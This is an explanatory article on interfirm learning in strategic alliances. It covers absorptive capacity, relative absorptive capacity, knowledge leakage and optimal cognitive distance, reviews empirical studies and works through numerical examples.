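# Relative absorptive capacity and learning races in strategic alliances

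## What does it mean for one firm to learn from an alliance partner?

A strategic alliance is an agreement between independent firms, by contract or through shared equity, to pool resources or work for a shared purpose. One reason firms enter alliances is to learn the partner's skills, but they seldom learn equally. Management researchers have tried to explain this difference since the late 1980s, and they often use two terms. Relative absorptive capacity is one firm's ability to learn from one particular other firm. A learning race is an alliance in which each partner tries to finish learning first so that it needs the other less.

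### Alliances and their forms

Mowery, Oxley and Silverman (1996), in *Strategic Alliances and Interfirm Knowledge Transfer*, trace the importance of alliances in international business to the beginning of the twentieth century, when firms set up joint ventures mainly to exploit natural resources. After 1975 alliances spread into semiconductors, computers, software and commercial aircraft, industries that had hardly used them before. Partners now did research and developed products together, which can require them to exchange far more knowledge than extracting resources does. Learning was only one motive. Development had become too costly and risky for many firms to undertake alone, shorter product lives made it urgent to reach foreign markets quickly, and some competitors wanted more market power. Janczak (2008), in *Knowledge and learning in strategic alliances*, points out that the partners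 may be rivals or firms in different trades, and that the agreement may cover a single activity or all of them.

An invented example shows the main forms of alliance. Suppose a large drug company wants a new medicine for an inflammatory disease. It knows how to run clinical trials and sell medicines. A small biotech firm knows how to design antibodies, the proteins from which the drug company hopes to make the medicine. Under a licence, the drug company pays to use an antibody that the biotech firm has designed and patented, and the two staffs hardly need to meet. Under a joint research contract, both firms put scientists on a common project and agree in advance how to divide the results. In an equity joint venture, they set up a separate company, own it together and send people to work in it. A consortium brings in more firms, often competitors, to pay for research that all of them can use.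 Governments sometimes sponsor consortia. A National Academies publication gives one reason, Ouchi and Bolton's argument that without enough collaboration between firms, a country will produce too little "leaky property", meaning knowledge whose benefits the inventor cannot keep to itself.

Mowery and his co-authors drew on a database of more than 9,000 alliances, most of them from the 1980s. Equity joint ventures made up 23 per cent, joint development agreements 22 per cent and licences 19 per cent. Joint research pacts and research corporations, the database's closest equivalent to consortia, were in a residual group that made up 5 per cent.

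Much of what makes a firm good at something is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. Such knowledge is hard to buy because it is hard to write a contract for something neither side can describe. An alliance can partly solve this problem by having the people who want the skill work alongside those who have it, and by giving both firms some oversight of that work.

### Absorptive capacity

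A firm that shares a laboratory with its partner also needs to be able to use what it sees there. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used the title phrase for a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on prior related knowledge, since people take in new ideas by linking them to ideas they already hold. For instance, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP. A firm builds up this knowledge partly by training staff and running factories, but above all through its own research and development (R&D), so R&D produces both new results and the ability to use other people's. Because the ability accumulates, a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may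 lose the means of judging which outside discoveries matter, and so see no reason to start again, which Cohen and Levinthal call lockout. In the drug company example, a company with a working group of protein chemists could follow the biotech scientists' work and explain it to colleagues at home, whereas one that had closed its protein laboratory years earlier might return with procedures that nobody on its staff could carry out.

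### Access, acquisition and leakage

"Learning" in an alliance can mean several things. Kale, Singh and Perlmutter (2000), in *Learning and Protection of Proprietary Assets in Strategic Alliances*, distinguish learning a partner's information or skills from getting better at working with that partner and from getting better at managing alliances in general. Their study concerns the first kind, as does most research on unequal learning, because a firm can take a partner's information and skills and use them for its own purposes.

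In *Competition for competence and interpartner learning within international strategic alliances*, Hamel (1991) complained that writers had seldom clearly separated gaining access to a partner's skills from "actually internalizing" them (quoted by Mowery and colleagues). The usual terms are now knowledge access and knowledge acquisition. If the drug company takes a licence, it has access to the biotech firm's skill and can sell a medicine containing its antibody, but may still be unable to design one. If, after three years of joint research, its own chemists can design the next antibody without the partner's help, it has acquired the skill.

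Grant and Baden-Fuller (2004), in *A Knowledge Accessing Theory of Strategic Alliances*, argued that the main advantage of alliances over both markets and single firms is access to a partner's knowledge. They called it simplistic to assume, as much of the early literature did, that firms form alliances to acquire that knowledge. In their account, a firm draws on its partner's knowledge "with the intention of maintaining its distinctive base of specialized knowledge". For example, one firm designs an advanced chip and another manufactures it, and neither wants to do the other's work. Such partners may grow less alike over time because each can concentrate on what it already does well, whereas acquiring knowledge makes partners more alike.

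The legal form of an alliance suggests how much contact the partners will have, but it is weak evidence of whether one firm is learning from the other or only gaining access to its knowledge. In *Who is My Partner and How Do We Dance?*, a study of 839 American biotechnology firms, Al-Laham, Amburgey and Baden-Fuller (2010) treated licences as access and joint research as learning, because joint research requires the partners' people to work together and a licence does not. But they acknowledged that the line is less sharp than researchers commonly suppose, since other studies of the same industry had found firms sharing a substantial amount of knowledge under licences to move development forward.

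Access and acquisition concern what the learner ends up able to do, not whether the owner of the knowledge meant to share it. Knowledge leakage occurs when a partner gains knowledge that the owner did not mean to share. Leakage is why firms in alliances must balance "trying to learn and trying to protect", in the words of Kale and colleagues. The biotech firm in the example has agreed to show the drug company only how it designs antibodies against one disease.

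Oxley and Sampson (2004), in *The Scope and Governance of International R&D Alliances*, list what a partner might still pick up, and the list applies easily to the two firms. The drug company's scientists may learn from a remark at a project meeting that the biotech firm has given up on a method, which saves them the trouble of trying it. They may see how many candidate antibodies the firm tests in a week and compare that with their own figure. They will notice which of its scientists are worth hiring away. They may come across written formulas, designs and procedures from other projects. If they work at the bench with the firm's people for long enough, they may also pick up tacit skill that is useful for any disease. Oxley and Sampson consider the hints, the comparisons and the names of key people arguably unavoidable in any R&D alliance, at least where they concern the technology on which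 the partners work together. A firm can better protect its documents through the contract, and its tacit skill by dividing the work so that each side does its part at its own site.

Leakage does not always amount to acquisition. Learning that a method has failed may save a firm a year's work, but it does not teach the firm to design an antibody. Leaked knowledge also benefits some partners more than others, because using it takes absorptive capacity. The remark about the abandoned method helps only a listener who knows the field well enough to see what it implies.

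### How researchers measure learning between firms

Researchers cannot directly observe knowledge passing from one firm to another, so they infer it from surveys of managers, patents, and long interviews about particular alliances. Much of the disagreement in this field arises because studies use different sources of evidence.

Surveys are the most direct way to measure what a firm has learned from its partner. Kale and colleagues, for instance, used survey data on a large sample of alliances of US-based firms to examine whether trust between the individuals who work together helps a firm both to learn and to protect its own skills. Surveys can capture tacit skill, since a manager may know that the company has become better at designing antibodies even if no document shows it. But the answers are still opinions. Managers cannot report leakage they never noticed, and a firm that has lost knowledge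 is badly placed to notice. A survey taken only once also provides no baseline from before the alliance. And when the same manager rates both trust and learning, a generally favorable view of the alliance will raise both ratings and make the two look connected.

Patents avoid the problem of opinion. Each American patent carries a list of the earlier patents on which it builds, and Mowery and colleagues reasoned that a firm that has learned from its partner should start to cite the partner's patents more often. They defined a cross-citation rate for firm i with respect to firm j:

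cross-citation rate (i, j) = citations to firm j's patents in firm i's patents ÷ all citations in firm i's patents

Suppose the drug company's patents from the years before the alliance contain 2,000 citations, 10 of them to the biotech firm, a rate of 0.5 per cent. If 40 out of 2,000 citations in the years afterwards are to the biotech firm, the rate has risen to 2 per cent, and the drug company has apparently learned something. The biotech firm's own rate of citing the drug company may not have changed.

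Mowery and his co-authors applied this to 792 alliances formed in 1985 and 1986. They calculated the "before" rate from patents that the firms applied for and received between 1979 and 1984, and the "after" rate from patents applied for from 1987 onwards and received before December 1994. For comparison, they used 858 random pairs of firms that had no alliance with each other. On average, the partners' citations to each other rose no more than those of the unallied pairs, but the changes, whether up or down, were larger among the partners. The researchers concluded that some partners had become more alike and others less alike, as one would expect if some alliances serve for acquisition and others for access.

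That reading is plausible, but it rests on small numbers. Before the alliances, the two partners' citation rates added up to less than 1 per cent on average, and one or two citations can sharply raise the rate of a firm with few patents. Individual changes in the sample ranged from a fall of 50 percentage points to a rise of 40. Firms also tend to choose partners whose patents they already cite, so allied pairs start from higher rates, which can vary more by chance.

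Patents have more basic limits, several of which Mowery and his co-authors set out themselves. A patent contains only knowledge that somebody has written down. If the drug company's technicians learn from the biotech firm's technicians how to tell by eye that a cell culture is about to fail, no patent will record it, and the same is true of most of what workers know on a factory floor. The researchers assumed that written and tacit knowledge move between firms together, and they cite support for this, but the assumption is weakest when the skill is a way of organising work. Industries also differ in how much they rely on patents, which matter a great deal in drugs and biotechnology but, as Al-Laham and colleagues note, do little or nothing to secure the returns to innovation in semiconductors or communication equipment. Finally, the patent officer compiles the list of citations, with help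 from the applicant, so a citation does not prove that the inventor read the partner's patent.

Case interviews can reveal what patents don't record. A researcher who spends weeks talking to engineers and managers on both sides can ask who visited whose plant, what they saw there and what they changed when they got home. Hamel based his account of learning between partners on detailed analysis of nine international alliances. But nine alliances are too few to show how common any pattern is, and people who describe an alliance years later know how it ended, which may affect their accounts. Mowery and colleagues saw "extraordinarily broad generalizations from minimal evidence" in the conclusions that some writers had drawn from such cases about the firms of entire countries.

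Still, Hamel's cases showed that "not all partners are equally adept at learning", a difference that an average over hundreds of alliances can easily hide. An executive of an American industrial products company told Hamel about a twenty-year alliance with a Japanese firm, which had learned the business from the Americans, mastered their process technology and now competed with them outside Japan. Both companies had signed the same agreement and had the same twenty years to learn from each other. Such unequal outcomes occur often enough in alliances to need an explanation other than the contract, which both partners share.

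## Why does a firm learn more from some partners than from others?

Absorptive capacity, which a firm builds largely through its own research, explains part of the inequality. But a firm's own research cannot explain why it may learn a great deal from one partner and very little from the next, since it brings the same staff and experience to both. Lane and Lubatkin (1998) pointed out in *Relative Absorptive-Capacity and Interorganizational Learning* that the usual definition gives a firm "an equal capacity to learn from all other organizations". They argued instead that the capacity depends on both firms in the pair.

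They called it relative absorptive capacity, and they called the learner the student firm and its partner the teacher firm. A firm can hold both roles at once. In the antibody alliance, the drug company is the student in antibody design and the teacher in clinical trials. Roles also change over time. In a doctoral thesis, Friedmann (2022) studied firms from emerging economies that had been students in their earlier alliances and later became teachers. They had learned from their former partners how to protect knowledge, and they used the same practices to protect their own in later alliances.

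### Three kinds of similarity

Lane and Lubatkin kept the three abilities in Cohen and Levinthal's definition and tied each to a similarity between the student firm and the teacher firm. The two firms should be similar in what they know, how they are organised and what they are trying to achieve. In their review *Absorptive Capacity*, Van den Bosch, Van Wijk and Volberda (2003) match these similarities to the know-what, know-how and know-why in a firm's knowledge.

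To recognise the value of what the teacher knows, the student needs basic knowledge similar to the teacher's but different specialised knowledge. Basic knowledge is the general science of a field, which in the antibody alliance would be immunology and protein chemistry. Specialised knowledge is what a firm has built on top of that, such as the biotech firm's way of choosing among thousands of candidate antibodies. A protein chemist from the drug company who sees a chart of test results can tell that the biotech firm is getting strong candidates unusually early. A colleague who has spent a career on small-molecule pills may not notice this. If the drug company already chose its candidates in the same way, the chemist would understand the results but learn nothing new from them.

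Assimilation depends on how the two firms are organised and how they pay people. Lane and Lubatkin used structure and pay as proxies for the systems and norms by which a firm handles knowledge, which are harder to observe. Their reasoning draws on Cohen and Levinthal, who argued that a firm's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of its employees' capacities because it also depends on how employees communicate and who holds which expertise. Suppose the biotech firm's bench scientists decide for themselves when to drop a weak candidate, and they own shares, so they lose nothing by dropping it early and the firm saves money. At the drug company, a committee has to approve the same decision, and bonuses depend on keeping projects alive. The visiting chemist can describe the biotech firm's practice accurately in a report, but colleagues at home have neither the authority nor the incentive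 to adopt it.

Whether a firm applies what it learns from a partner depends on how similar the two firms' dominant logics are. A firm's dominant logic is its managers' shared view of which problems matter and how the firm makes money. Lane and Lubatkin took the term from earlier work by the management scholars Prahalad and Bettis. If the drug company wants medicines for very large groups of patients and the biotech firm works on rare diseases, the drug company may understand a technique for making small batches and be able to carry it out, but still find no use for it.

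The three parts may be harder to separate in a firm than in theory. Dominant logic may determine whether a firm looks outside at all, long before it has anything to apply. Van den Bosch and colleagues describe a "classical" management logic in which managers treat the firm's environment as a closed system, do not regard it as a source of valuable knowledge and so lack absorptive capacity. Two firms with this logic would be very similar, but neither would learn anything. Similar logics can therefore help only if they allow firms to learn from outsiders.

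### The test on drug and biotechnology firms

Lane and Lubatkin tested their model on a sample of research alliances between pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies, and treated the pharmaceutical company as the student. They tried to explain how successfully the student learned. According to Van den Bosch and colleagues, Lane and Lubatkin measured relative absorptive capacity through expert evaluations.

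Five similarities went with more learning, as they had predicted:

- basic knowledge;
- the formalisation of lower management, meaning how far junior managers work by written rules;
- the centralisation of research, meaning how far decisions about research rest with a few people at the top;
- compensation practices;
- research communities, meaning the scientific circles in which the two firms' people take part.

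A pharmaceutical company learned more when its employees and its partner's published in more of the same outlets. This overlap apparently represents a shared dominant logic, since scientists in the same community tend to agree on which problems are worth solving.

Half of Lane and Lubatkin's claim about knowledge was that a student learns more when the teacher's specialised knowledge differs from its own, but they do not list this among their confirmed predictions. Their results support the need for common ground more than they support this idea. A student still seems to have nothing to gain from a teacher who knows exactly the same things, but that is the extreme case, and real partners differ by varying amounts.

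The result is a positive association between learning and five particular similarities between partners, so learning tended to be higher where a given similarity was higher. Writers sometimes say that partners learn from each other in proportion to their similarity, but the result does not show that twice the similarity brought twice the learning. The study also gives no reason to expect two firms to learn well from each other just because they have the same size, nationality and product range.

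Lane and Lubatkin also found that their measures explained more of the variation in learning than R&D spending, the established measure, did. But R&D spending is a weak comparison. A firm's R&D spending is the same whoever its partner is, so it cannot explain why the firm learns more from one partner than from another. It is also an imperfect guide to a firm's general ability. Mowery and colleagues, quoted by Van den Bosch and colleagues, objected that it "measures inputs to the creation of capabilities" and shows little about whether the capabilities have changed. Lane and Lubatkin's result is therefore good evidence that features of the pair matter, but weaker evidence that these five are the right ones.

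The measure of shared research communities may also partly reflect the breadth of a single firm. A company whose scientists publish widely will share outlets with almost any partner. Deeds used the total number of research communities in which a biotechnology company took part to measure that company's own absorptive capacity. Some of what looks like a good match between two firms could therefore be the general strength of one of them.

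Lane and Lubatkin's test also related similarities to learning without giving much evidence about the steps in between. If firms with similar pay policies learn more from each other, the cause could be easier assimilation, as the theory holds, or their scientists could get on better and talk more. Van den Bosch and colleagues see this as a general weakness of the field, where researchers often measure absorptive capacity by the things they believe produce it.

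It is also unclear how well the result applies outside drugs and biotechnology, where firms' scientists publish often and two companies can belong to the same scientific community without having had any contact. Engineers in most manufacturing industries publish much less, so a researcher would need another sign that two firms are interested in the same problems. In *The temporal effects of relative and firm-level absorptive capacity on interorganizational learning*, Schildt, Keil and Maula (2012) used patent citations to trace learning over time and found that technological similarity increased learning only modestly.

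### Similarity is the same in both directions

Lane and Lubatkin asked why a student firm learns more from one teacher firm than from another. Similarity between the firms can explain that. It does not easily explain why one partner learns more than the other within a single alliance, because a drug company resembles a biotech firm exactly as much as the biotech firm resembles the drug company.

Write S(A, B) for the similarity of firms A and B, and suppose that learning depends on similarity alone:

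what A learns from B = a + b × S(A, B)

what B learns from A = a + b × S(B, A)

Here a and b are constants. Because S(A, B) and S(B, A) are the same number, the two firms must learn the same amount. Splitting similarity into five kinds does not change this, because each kind is also the same from both sides. Nor does adding the difference in specialised knowledge, because A's specialism differs from B's by as much as B's differs from A's.

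Relative absorptive capacity is defined as the ability of a student firm to learn from a teacher firm, but the similarities that are meant to produce it are the same whichever firm is the student. Lane and Lubatkin could explain why a firm's learning varies from partner to partner because they studied pairs of firms rather than single firms, but they left out the differences between the two partners. Van den Bosch and colleagues note that Veugelers and Kesteloot had studied such differences in 1996, asking how unequal absorptive capacities affect the chances of a successful research joint venture.

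The explanation must therefore also include the firm's own absorptive capacity. But two equally able firms can still learn unequal amounts, because partners can differ in at least three other ways.

One reason is that some partners' knowledge is more relevant to the firm's own work. The drug company could use better antibody design in dozens of projects. The biotech firm would have little use for the drug company's experience of running trials with thousands of patients if it plans to license every medicine it invents to a larger company, because it would never run such a trial itself.

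Partners can also differ in how much effort they put into learning. The drug company might send eight chemists to the joint laboratory, rotate them every six months and ask each to teach a course when they return. The biotech firm, with forty employees and a deadline to meet, might send nobody to the drug company.

One partner may also be more open than the other. A biotech firm that explains its methods in detail to reassure a paying customer reveals more than a drug company whose lawyers review every slide. Hamel called this openness "transparency", and in his account of learning between partners, effort follows largely from what he called "intent".

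Some invented numbers show how these might combine with similarity. Suppose that learning is the product of four quantities, each between 0 and 1:

learning = similarity × relevance × effort × openness of the teacher

Suppose similarity is 0.5. For the drug company, relevance is 0.8, effort is 0.9 and the biotech firm's openness is 0.5, and multiplying the four values gives 0.18. For the biotech firm, relevance is 0.6, effort is 0.3 and the drug company's openness is 0.5, which gives 0.045. The drug company learns four times as much. If similarity rises to 0.8 and nothing else changes, the figures become 0.288 and 0.072. The drug company still learns four times as much, but the gap widens from 0.135 to 0.216.

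On these assumptions, similarity does not affect which firm learns more, but it magnifies the gap created by differences in effort and openness. When two firms are very different, even a large inequality in effort and openness has little effect, since neither can absorb much. Between close competitors in the same field, the same inequality could matter a lot. This depends on similarity, effort and openness multiplying. If they added up instead, similarity would raise both firms' learning equally and leave the gap unchanged. Multiplication seems closer to the truth, at least at the extremes, because a firm that makes no effort learns nothing from even the most similar partner.

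One way to get a directional version of similarity is to count the share of the teacher's fields that the student also works in. Say the drug company works in 100 technical fields and the biotech firm in 10, and they have 8 in common. The drug company then works in 80 per cent of the biotech firm's fields, while the biotech firm works in only 8 per cent of the drug company's. This gives the broader firm an advantage as a student, though the difference would matter little to a small firm that wants to learn only about the 8 shared fields.

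### Joint ventures in Hungary

Some of the missing quantities appear in a series of studies of joint ventures in Hungary. After the end of socialism, local managers needed new technical and managerial skills quickly, and a foreign partner was an obvious source. In these studies, the student is the joint venture and the teacher is the foreign company that owns part of it. This settles the direction of learning and allows researchers to ask what the teacher did as well as how similar the two were.

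In *Knowledge acquisition from foreign parents in international joint ventures*, Lyles and Salk (1996) used a 1993 survey and found that ventures learned more if they were flexible, had clearly stated goals, and had a foreign parent that trained their managers and had an explicit duty to pass on its skills. The third of ventures that learned most used staff sent from abroad significantly more than those that learned little. Cultural conflict was associated with less learning, but the association was significant only where the two parents held equal shares.

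Three years later, Lane, Salk and Lyles (2001) used these ventures again in *Absorptive capacity, learning, and performance in international joint ventures* to test a model with the same three abilities. They proposed that a venture's ability to understand its foreign parent's knowledge depends on trust between the parents and on the venture's relative absorptive capacity. They also proposed that its ability to assimilate that knowledge depends on structures and processes for learning, such as training by the parent, and that its ability to apply the knowledge depends on its strategy and on how well it trains its own people.

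The evidence supported much of this. Ventures reported learning more when their business was close to the foreign parent's, when the parents' cultures were compatible, when the venture was flexible and when the foreign parent provided training. They also reported learning more if they had already learned from the same parent, which suggests that the ability to learn from a particular partner accumulates, much as Cohen and Levinthal thought a firm's general ability to learn does. A venture's performance was associated with its strategy, its own training and the knowledge it had acquired.

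Contrary to the researchers' expectations, trust was not associated with learning, though it was associated with performance. The same was true of management support from the foreign parent. Van den Bosch and colleagues summarise the study as showing that the factors behind understanding and assimilation affect learning, while those behind application affect performance. Trust and management support do not fit that summary, because Lane and colleagues had placed trust under understanding, and support from the parent belongs with assimilation. Parents that trust each other may waste less time on disputes, which would improve a venture's performance whether or not it learned anything. It is equally possible that a profitable venture makes its parents trust each other more.

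Lyles, Dhanaraj and colleagues (2003), in *Revisiting Absorptive Capacity in IJVs in Transitional Economies*, repeated the test with a 2001 survey of 120 Hungarian ventures, most of them at least eight years old. Bilingual interviewers asked each venture's president or a senior manager a fixed list of questions. To measure learning, they asked for ratings from 1 to 5 of how much the venture had learned from its foreign parent in each of six areas, ranging from manufacturing processes to foreign tastes. The results differed considerably from the earlier ones.

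| Factor | Lane and colleagues, 1996 survey | Lyles and colleagues, 2001 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Went with performance, not learning | Went with learning |
| Management support from the foreign parent | Went with performance, not learning | Went with learning |
| Business close to the foreign parent's | Went with learning | No clear link with learning once other factors are in the model |
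| Cultural compatibility | Went with learning | No link with learning |
| Flexibility; training by the foreign parent | Went with learning | Weak links with learning, which vanish in the full model |
| Knowledge acquired from the foreign parent | Went with performance | No link with performance |
| The venture's own training | Went with performance | Went with performance |

The full model for 2001 explained 46 per cent of the variation in reported learning, and only the venture's trust in its foreign parent and the parent's management support made a clear contribution. This fits poorly with the theory of relative absorptive capacity, because closeness of business and cultural compatibility are the survey's nearest equivalents to Lane and Lubatkin's similarities. Ventures in a business close to the foreign parent's reported somewhat more learning, with a correlation of 0.26, but the link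 was no longer significant once the model included trust and the parent's influence over decisions.

Part of the change may come from how the surveys measured trust. The 1996 survey used a single question. The 2001 survey used four, including whether the venture's manager had ever felt misled by the foreign parent and whether informal agreements counted for as much as formal contracts. These questions measure trust between the venture and its foreign parent, whereas the original theory was about trust between the two parents. Lyles and colleagues think their version is more accurate, and it is certainly closer to the relationship through which the knowledge had to pass. They also suggest that older ventures rely less on the parent's training, which would explain why training had become less important. The two surveys alone can't show which explanation is right.

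Lyles and colleagues were more surprised to find no link between knowledge and performance. They asked managers to pick, from ten diagrams, the one that best showed how much the venture had learned from its foreign parent over the years, and then sorted the answers into four groups. About 29 per cent reported little or no learning throughout, 27 per cent had learned much at the beginning but little recently, 18 per cent had seen learning fall and then recover, and 6 per cent had learned continually. The groups did not differ significantly in performance. Hungarian owners held the majority in 66 per cent of the ventures that reported little or no learning, so the foreign parent may never have been much involved in them. Lyles and colleagues suggest that by 2001 the ventures had begun to develop their own knowledge and needed less of their parents' knowledge.

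Another possibility is that the survey included only ventures still in business. Ventures that had learned nothing and failed by 2001 would be missing, and the survivors that had learned nothing would be those that managed without learning. This would hide even a large benefit of learning.

Both studies also depend on what managers said about their own companies. In the 2001 study, a single manager at each venture rated trust, support and learning in the same interview, so liking the foreign parent may have raised all three ratings. It is also uncertain which came first, because trust may lead to learning, but a manager who has learned a great deal from a parent has good reason to trust it. Lyles and colleagues acknowledge the single-respondent problem and propose following the same ventures directly over time.

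The most important limit of this evidence for alliances between rivals is that the foreign parents had strong reason to teach. A foreign parent owns part of its venture and gains when the venture improves, so it can easily show goodwill through management support and training. A competitor that shares a laboratory gains much less from its partner's progress and may lose by it. The surveys also tracked knowledge only from parent to venture. Lyles and colleagues write that they still do not know how knowledge flows from a venture up to its parent, so nobody can say which side of these alliances learned more.

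## How different should two partners be?

Lane and Lubatkin's results supported the need for similarity more than the need for difference, but a firm choosing a partner has to weigh both. Suppose the drug company in the antibody example could choose among three partners. Its chemists could easily follow the work of another drug company with similar laboratories, but they would already know most of it. A company that designs computer chips knows a great deal that they don't, but they would barely understand a seminar there. The biotech firm lies between the two.

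Nooteboom, Vanhaverbeke and colleagues (2006) argue in *Optimal Cognitive Distance and Absorptive Capacity* that differences between partners are the source of anything new as well as an obstacle, and they criticize earlier writers for mostly treating them as an obstacle. They use "cognitive distance" for how differently two firms perceive, interpret and judge things. It grows when firms develop in different surroundings. Technological distance is narrower and means how little two firms' technical fields overlap. Researchers usually measure technological distance as a proxy for cognitive distance.

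### A simple model

Let d be the distance between two firms. Novelty, or how much the partner knows that the firm does not, rises with distance, while the firm's understanding of its partner falls. Learning is the product of the two:

novelty = n0 + n1·d

understanding = u0 − u1·d

learning = (n0 + n1·d) × (u0 − u1·d)

Here n0 is the novelty that a firm finds even in a partner just like itself, and u0 is how well it understands such a partner. The other two constants, n1 and u1, are the rates at which novelty grows and understanding fades. Multiplying out gives:

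learning = n0·u0 + (n1·u0 − n0·u1)·d − n1·u1·d²

Because the squared term is negative, learning first rises with distance and then falls, provided that n1·u0 is greater than n0·u1. This is the inverted U for which most studies look. At the top of the curve the slope is zero, which gives the best distance, d*:

n1·u0 − n0·u1 − 2·n1·u1·d* = 0

d* = u0/(2·u1) − n0/(2·n1)

In the simplest case, n0 is 0 and both n1 and u1 are 1, so learning is d × (u0 − d). A firm with u0 = 1 learns most at a distance of 0.5. A more capable learner with u0 = 1.4 learns most at 0.7, so it should look for partners that differ more from it.

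The best distance is shorter if a firm can also gain from a partner like itself. With n0 = 0.4 and u0 = 1, it falls from 0.5 to 0.3. If n1 is also only 0.4, it falls to zero, and the firm should choose the most similar partner it can find. Nooteboom and colleagues expect something like this in exploitation (refining and extending existing technology), as opposed to exploration (trying out new technology). For example, two firms trying to make an existing medicine more cheaply need to coordinate quickly and without errors, and surprises mostly hinder that.

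In the model, two partners can learn different amounts because u0 can differ between them, even though distance is the same for both. In the simplest case, a firm with u0 = 1.4 learns d × (1.4 − d) and a partner with u0 = 1 learns d × (1 − d), a gap of 0.4 × d. At a distance of 0.2 they learn 0.24 and 0.16, and at 0.7 they learn 0.49 and 0.21. A difference in general ability therefore matters more between distant partners, whereas unequal effort and openness, if they multiply with similarity, matter more between close ones.

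The inverted U follows from the model's assumptions, so only data can show whether there is a peak in practice and where it lies. Real partners may all lie on one side of it. If u0 were 3 in the simplest case, for example, the best distance would be 1.5. On a scale where firms with nothing in common are at a distance of 1, learning would then increase with distance across the whole range.

### Measuring distance with patents

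Many researchers measure technological distance with a method that the economist Adam Jaffe introduced in 1986. Patent offices sort patents into technical classes, so a researcher can calculate the share of a firm's patents in each class. If f(i, k) is the share of firm i's patents in class k, then:

proximity (i, j) = Σ f(i, k)·f(j, k) ÷ √[Σ f(i, k)² × Σ f(j, k)²]

where each sum runs over all the classes. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two firms' lists of shares. It is 1 if both firms have the same mix of patents and 0 if they have no class in common. Distance is 1 minus proximity.

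Suppose 60 per cent of the drug company's patents are in conventional drugs and 40 per cent in antibodies, while 40 per cent of the biotech firm's are in antibodies and 60 per cent in cell culture. With the fields in the order conventional drugs, antibodies and cell culture, the lists are (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). Antibodies are the only field in which both firms have patents, so the top of the fraction is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Each firm's squared shares add up to 0.52, so the bottom is also 0.52. Proximity is 0.16 ÷ 0.52, or about 0.31, and distance is about 0.69.

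The measure depends on how a firm's patents are spread across patent classes, not on how many it has, so researchers can compare a small firm with a very large one. But it treats any two different classes as equally far apart, so a firm that patents only antibodies is as distant from a vaccine maker as from a maker of car brakes if it shares no class with either. Small firms can also look more distant than they are, because a firm with two patents appears in few classes and will overlap little with almost any partner.

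### Exploration, exploitation and the R&D stock

Nooteboom and colleagues tested their model on large chemical, car and pharmaceutical companies. Their data cover 116 companies and 994 technology alliances between 1986 and 1996, though the main regressions include only 85 of the companies. They could not trace patents to particular alliances, so they related the number of patents a company obtained each year to its average distance from all its partners. They measured distance on a scale from 0 to 100, using a measure related to Jaffe's and based on the correlation between two companies' patterns of specialisation. A patent counted as exploratory if the company had not patented in that class in the previous five years. All other patents counted as exploitative.

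Exploratory patents rose with distance up to 38.1 and then fell, while exploitative patents declined as distance grew. Both results fit the model, since distance should help most when a firm wants something new.

Nooteboom and colleagues estimate that performance is 162 per cent higher at the best distance between partners than at zero distance. However, their statistical model predicts the logarithm of the number of patents, and a difference of 1.62 on that scale means about five times as many patents. No company in the sample was at zero distance from its partners. The distances ranged from 4.7 to 52.5 and averaged 41.8, which is close to the best distance. Based on the study's coefficients, a company at the average distance would gain less than 2 per cent more exploratory patents by moving to the best distance, and a company at 52.5 would get about a fifth fewer than at the best distance.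 Most of these companies therefore had little to gain from choosing partners at a better distance.

The study also tested whether more capable learners do better with more distant partners. The researchers measured a company's accumulated R&D, or R&D stock, by counting its patents from the previous five years. They expected a larger stock to raise u0 and so help most at long distances. Companies with larger stocks did produce more patents of both kinds, but their advantage shrank as distance grew.

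The "boredom hypothesis" of Nooteboom and colleagues fitted the data best. A firm that already works in many fields finds less that is new in any partner, so novelty rises more slowly with distance (n1 is lower). They conclude that the more a firm knows, the further away it must look for novelty.

That is true of finding a given amount of novelty, but it does not mean the best distance is greater. In the model, a lower n1 reduces the best distance. Take n0 = 0.4 and u1 = 1. A firm with u0 = 1 and n1 = 1 has a best distance of 0.3. Raising u0 to 1.4 increases it to 0.5, but if the same experience also halves n1, it returns to 0.3. So the advice that capable learners should choose more distant partners holds only if experience improves understanding more than it reduces novelty, and these results give little reason to assume that.

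### Contracts and joint ventures

Sampson (2007), in *R&D Alliances and Firm Performance*, asked whether the form of an alliance changes how much technological distance the partners can manage. She studied 463 R&D alliances in telecommunications equipment that began between 1991 and 1993 and involved 487 firms. She measured distance with Jaffe's method and counted each firm's patents over the four years after the alliance began, giving more weight to those cited more often by later patents.

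Again the curve was an inverted U, peaking at a distance of 0.62. For an otherwise typical firm, Sampson's estimates predict 398 weighted patents at the peak, 27 at the shortest distance in the sample (0.13) and 83 at the longest (1.00).

The best distance was 0.63 for alliances under contract and 0.76 for equity joint ventures. Joint ventures did better than contracts at distances above 0.53 and worse below it. Sampson attributes this to a joint venture's own staff and shared board, which help people from the two firms develop common routines and let each firm watch what happens to the knowledge it contributes. Close partners need this less, and joint decisions slow them down. In terms of the model, a joint venture lowers u1, the rate at which understanding fades. With n0 = 0 and u0 = n1 = 1, cutting u1 from 1 to 0.8 moves the best distance from 0.5 to about 0.63.

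The direction of these results is more believable than their size. At a distance of 0.68, the estimates predict 11,274 weighted patents for a firm in a joint venture and 306 for a firm in a contract alliance, although no firm in the sample had more than 6,420. Only 65 of the alliances were joint ventures. The counts also include all of a firm's patents, and the choice of one partner seems unlikely to multiply a whole company's output several times. Part of the difference may come from small firms, which tend to look distant from their partners and also obtain few patents later. Sampson adjusted for earlier patents, but this may not remove all of this effect.

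The distances were also concentrated near the maximum of 1.00. The average was 0.94, and at least half the observations were at or very near the maximum, partly because Sampson assigned it to the 64 alliances in which no firm held patents. She found similar results when she excluded those alliances, and when she excluded every alliance at the maximum. Even so, her estimates for very similar firms rest on few pairs.

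### How the effect changes over time

The effect of technological distance between partners may change over the course of an alliance. Schildt and colleagues found that learning, measured by patent citations, rose and then fell over an alliance's life. Technological similarity had a modest effect in the early stages, but moderate similarity increased learning substantially later on. Higher R&D intensity (research spending relative to firm size) was associated with slower learning at first and considerably faster learning later.

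They suggest that a firm's capacity to absorb knowledge limits learning early on and that its capacity to exploit knowledge limits it later. This is a little surprising, because similarity is supposed to help firms understand each other, which should matter most at the beginning. Perhaps any two partners can pick up the obvious things quickly, but only similar partners can go on to the harder ones. Or early citations may reflect work the firms did before they met. In any case, a study that counts patents over a fixed period after an alliance begins will mix the early and late stages.

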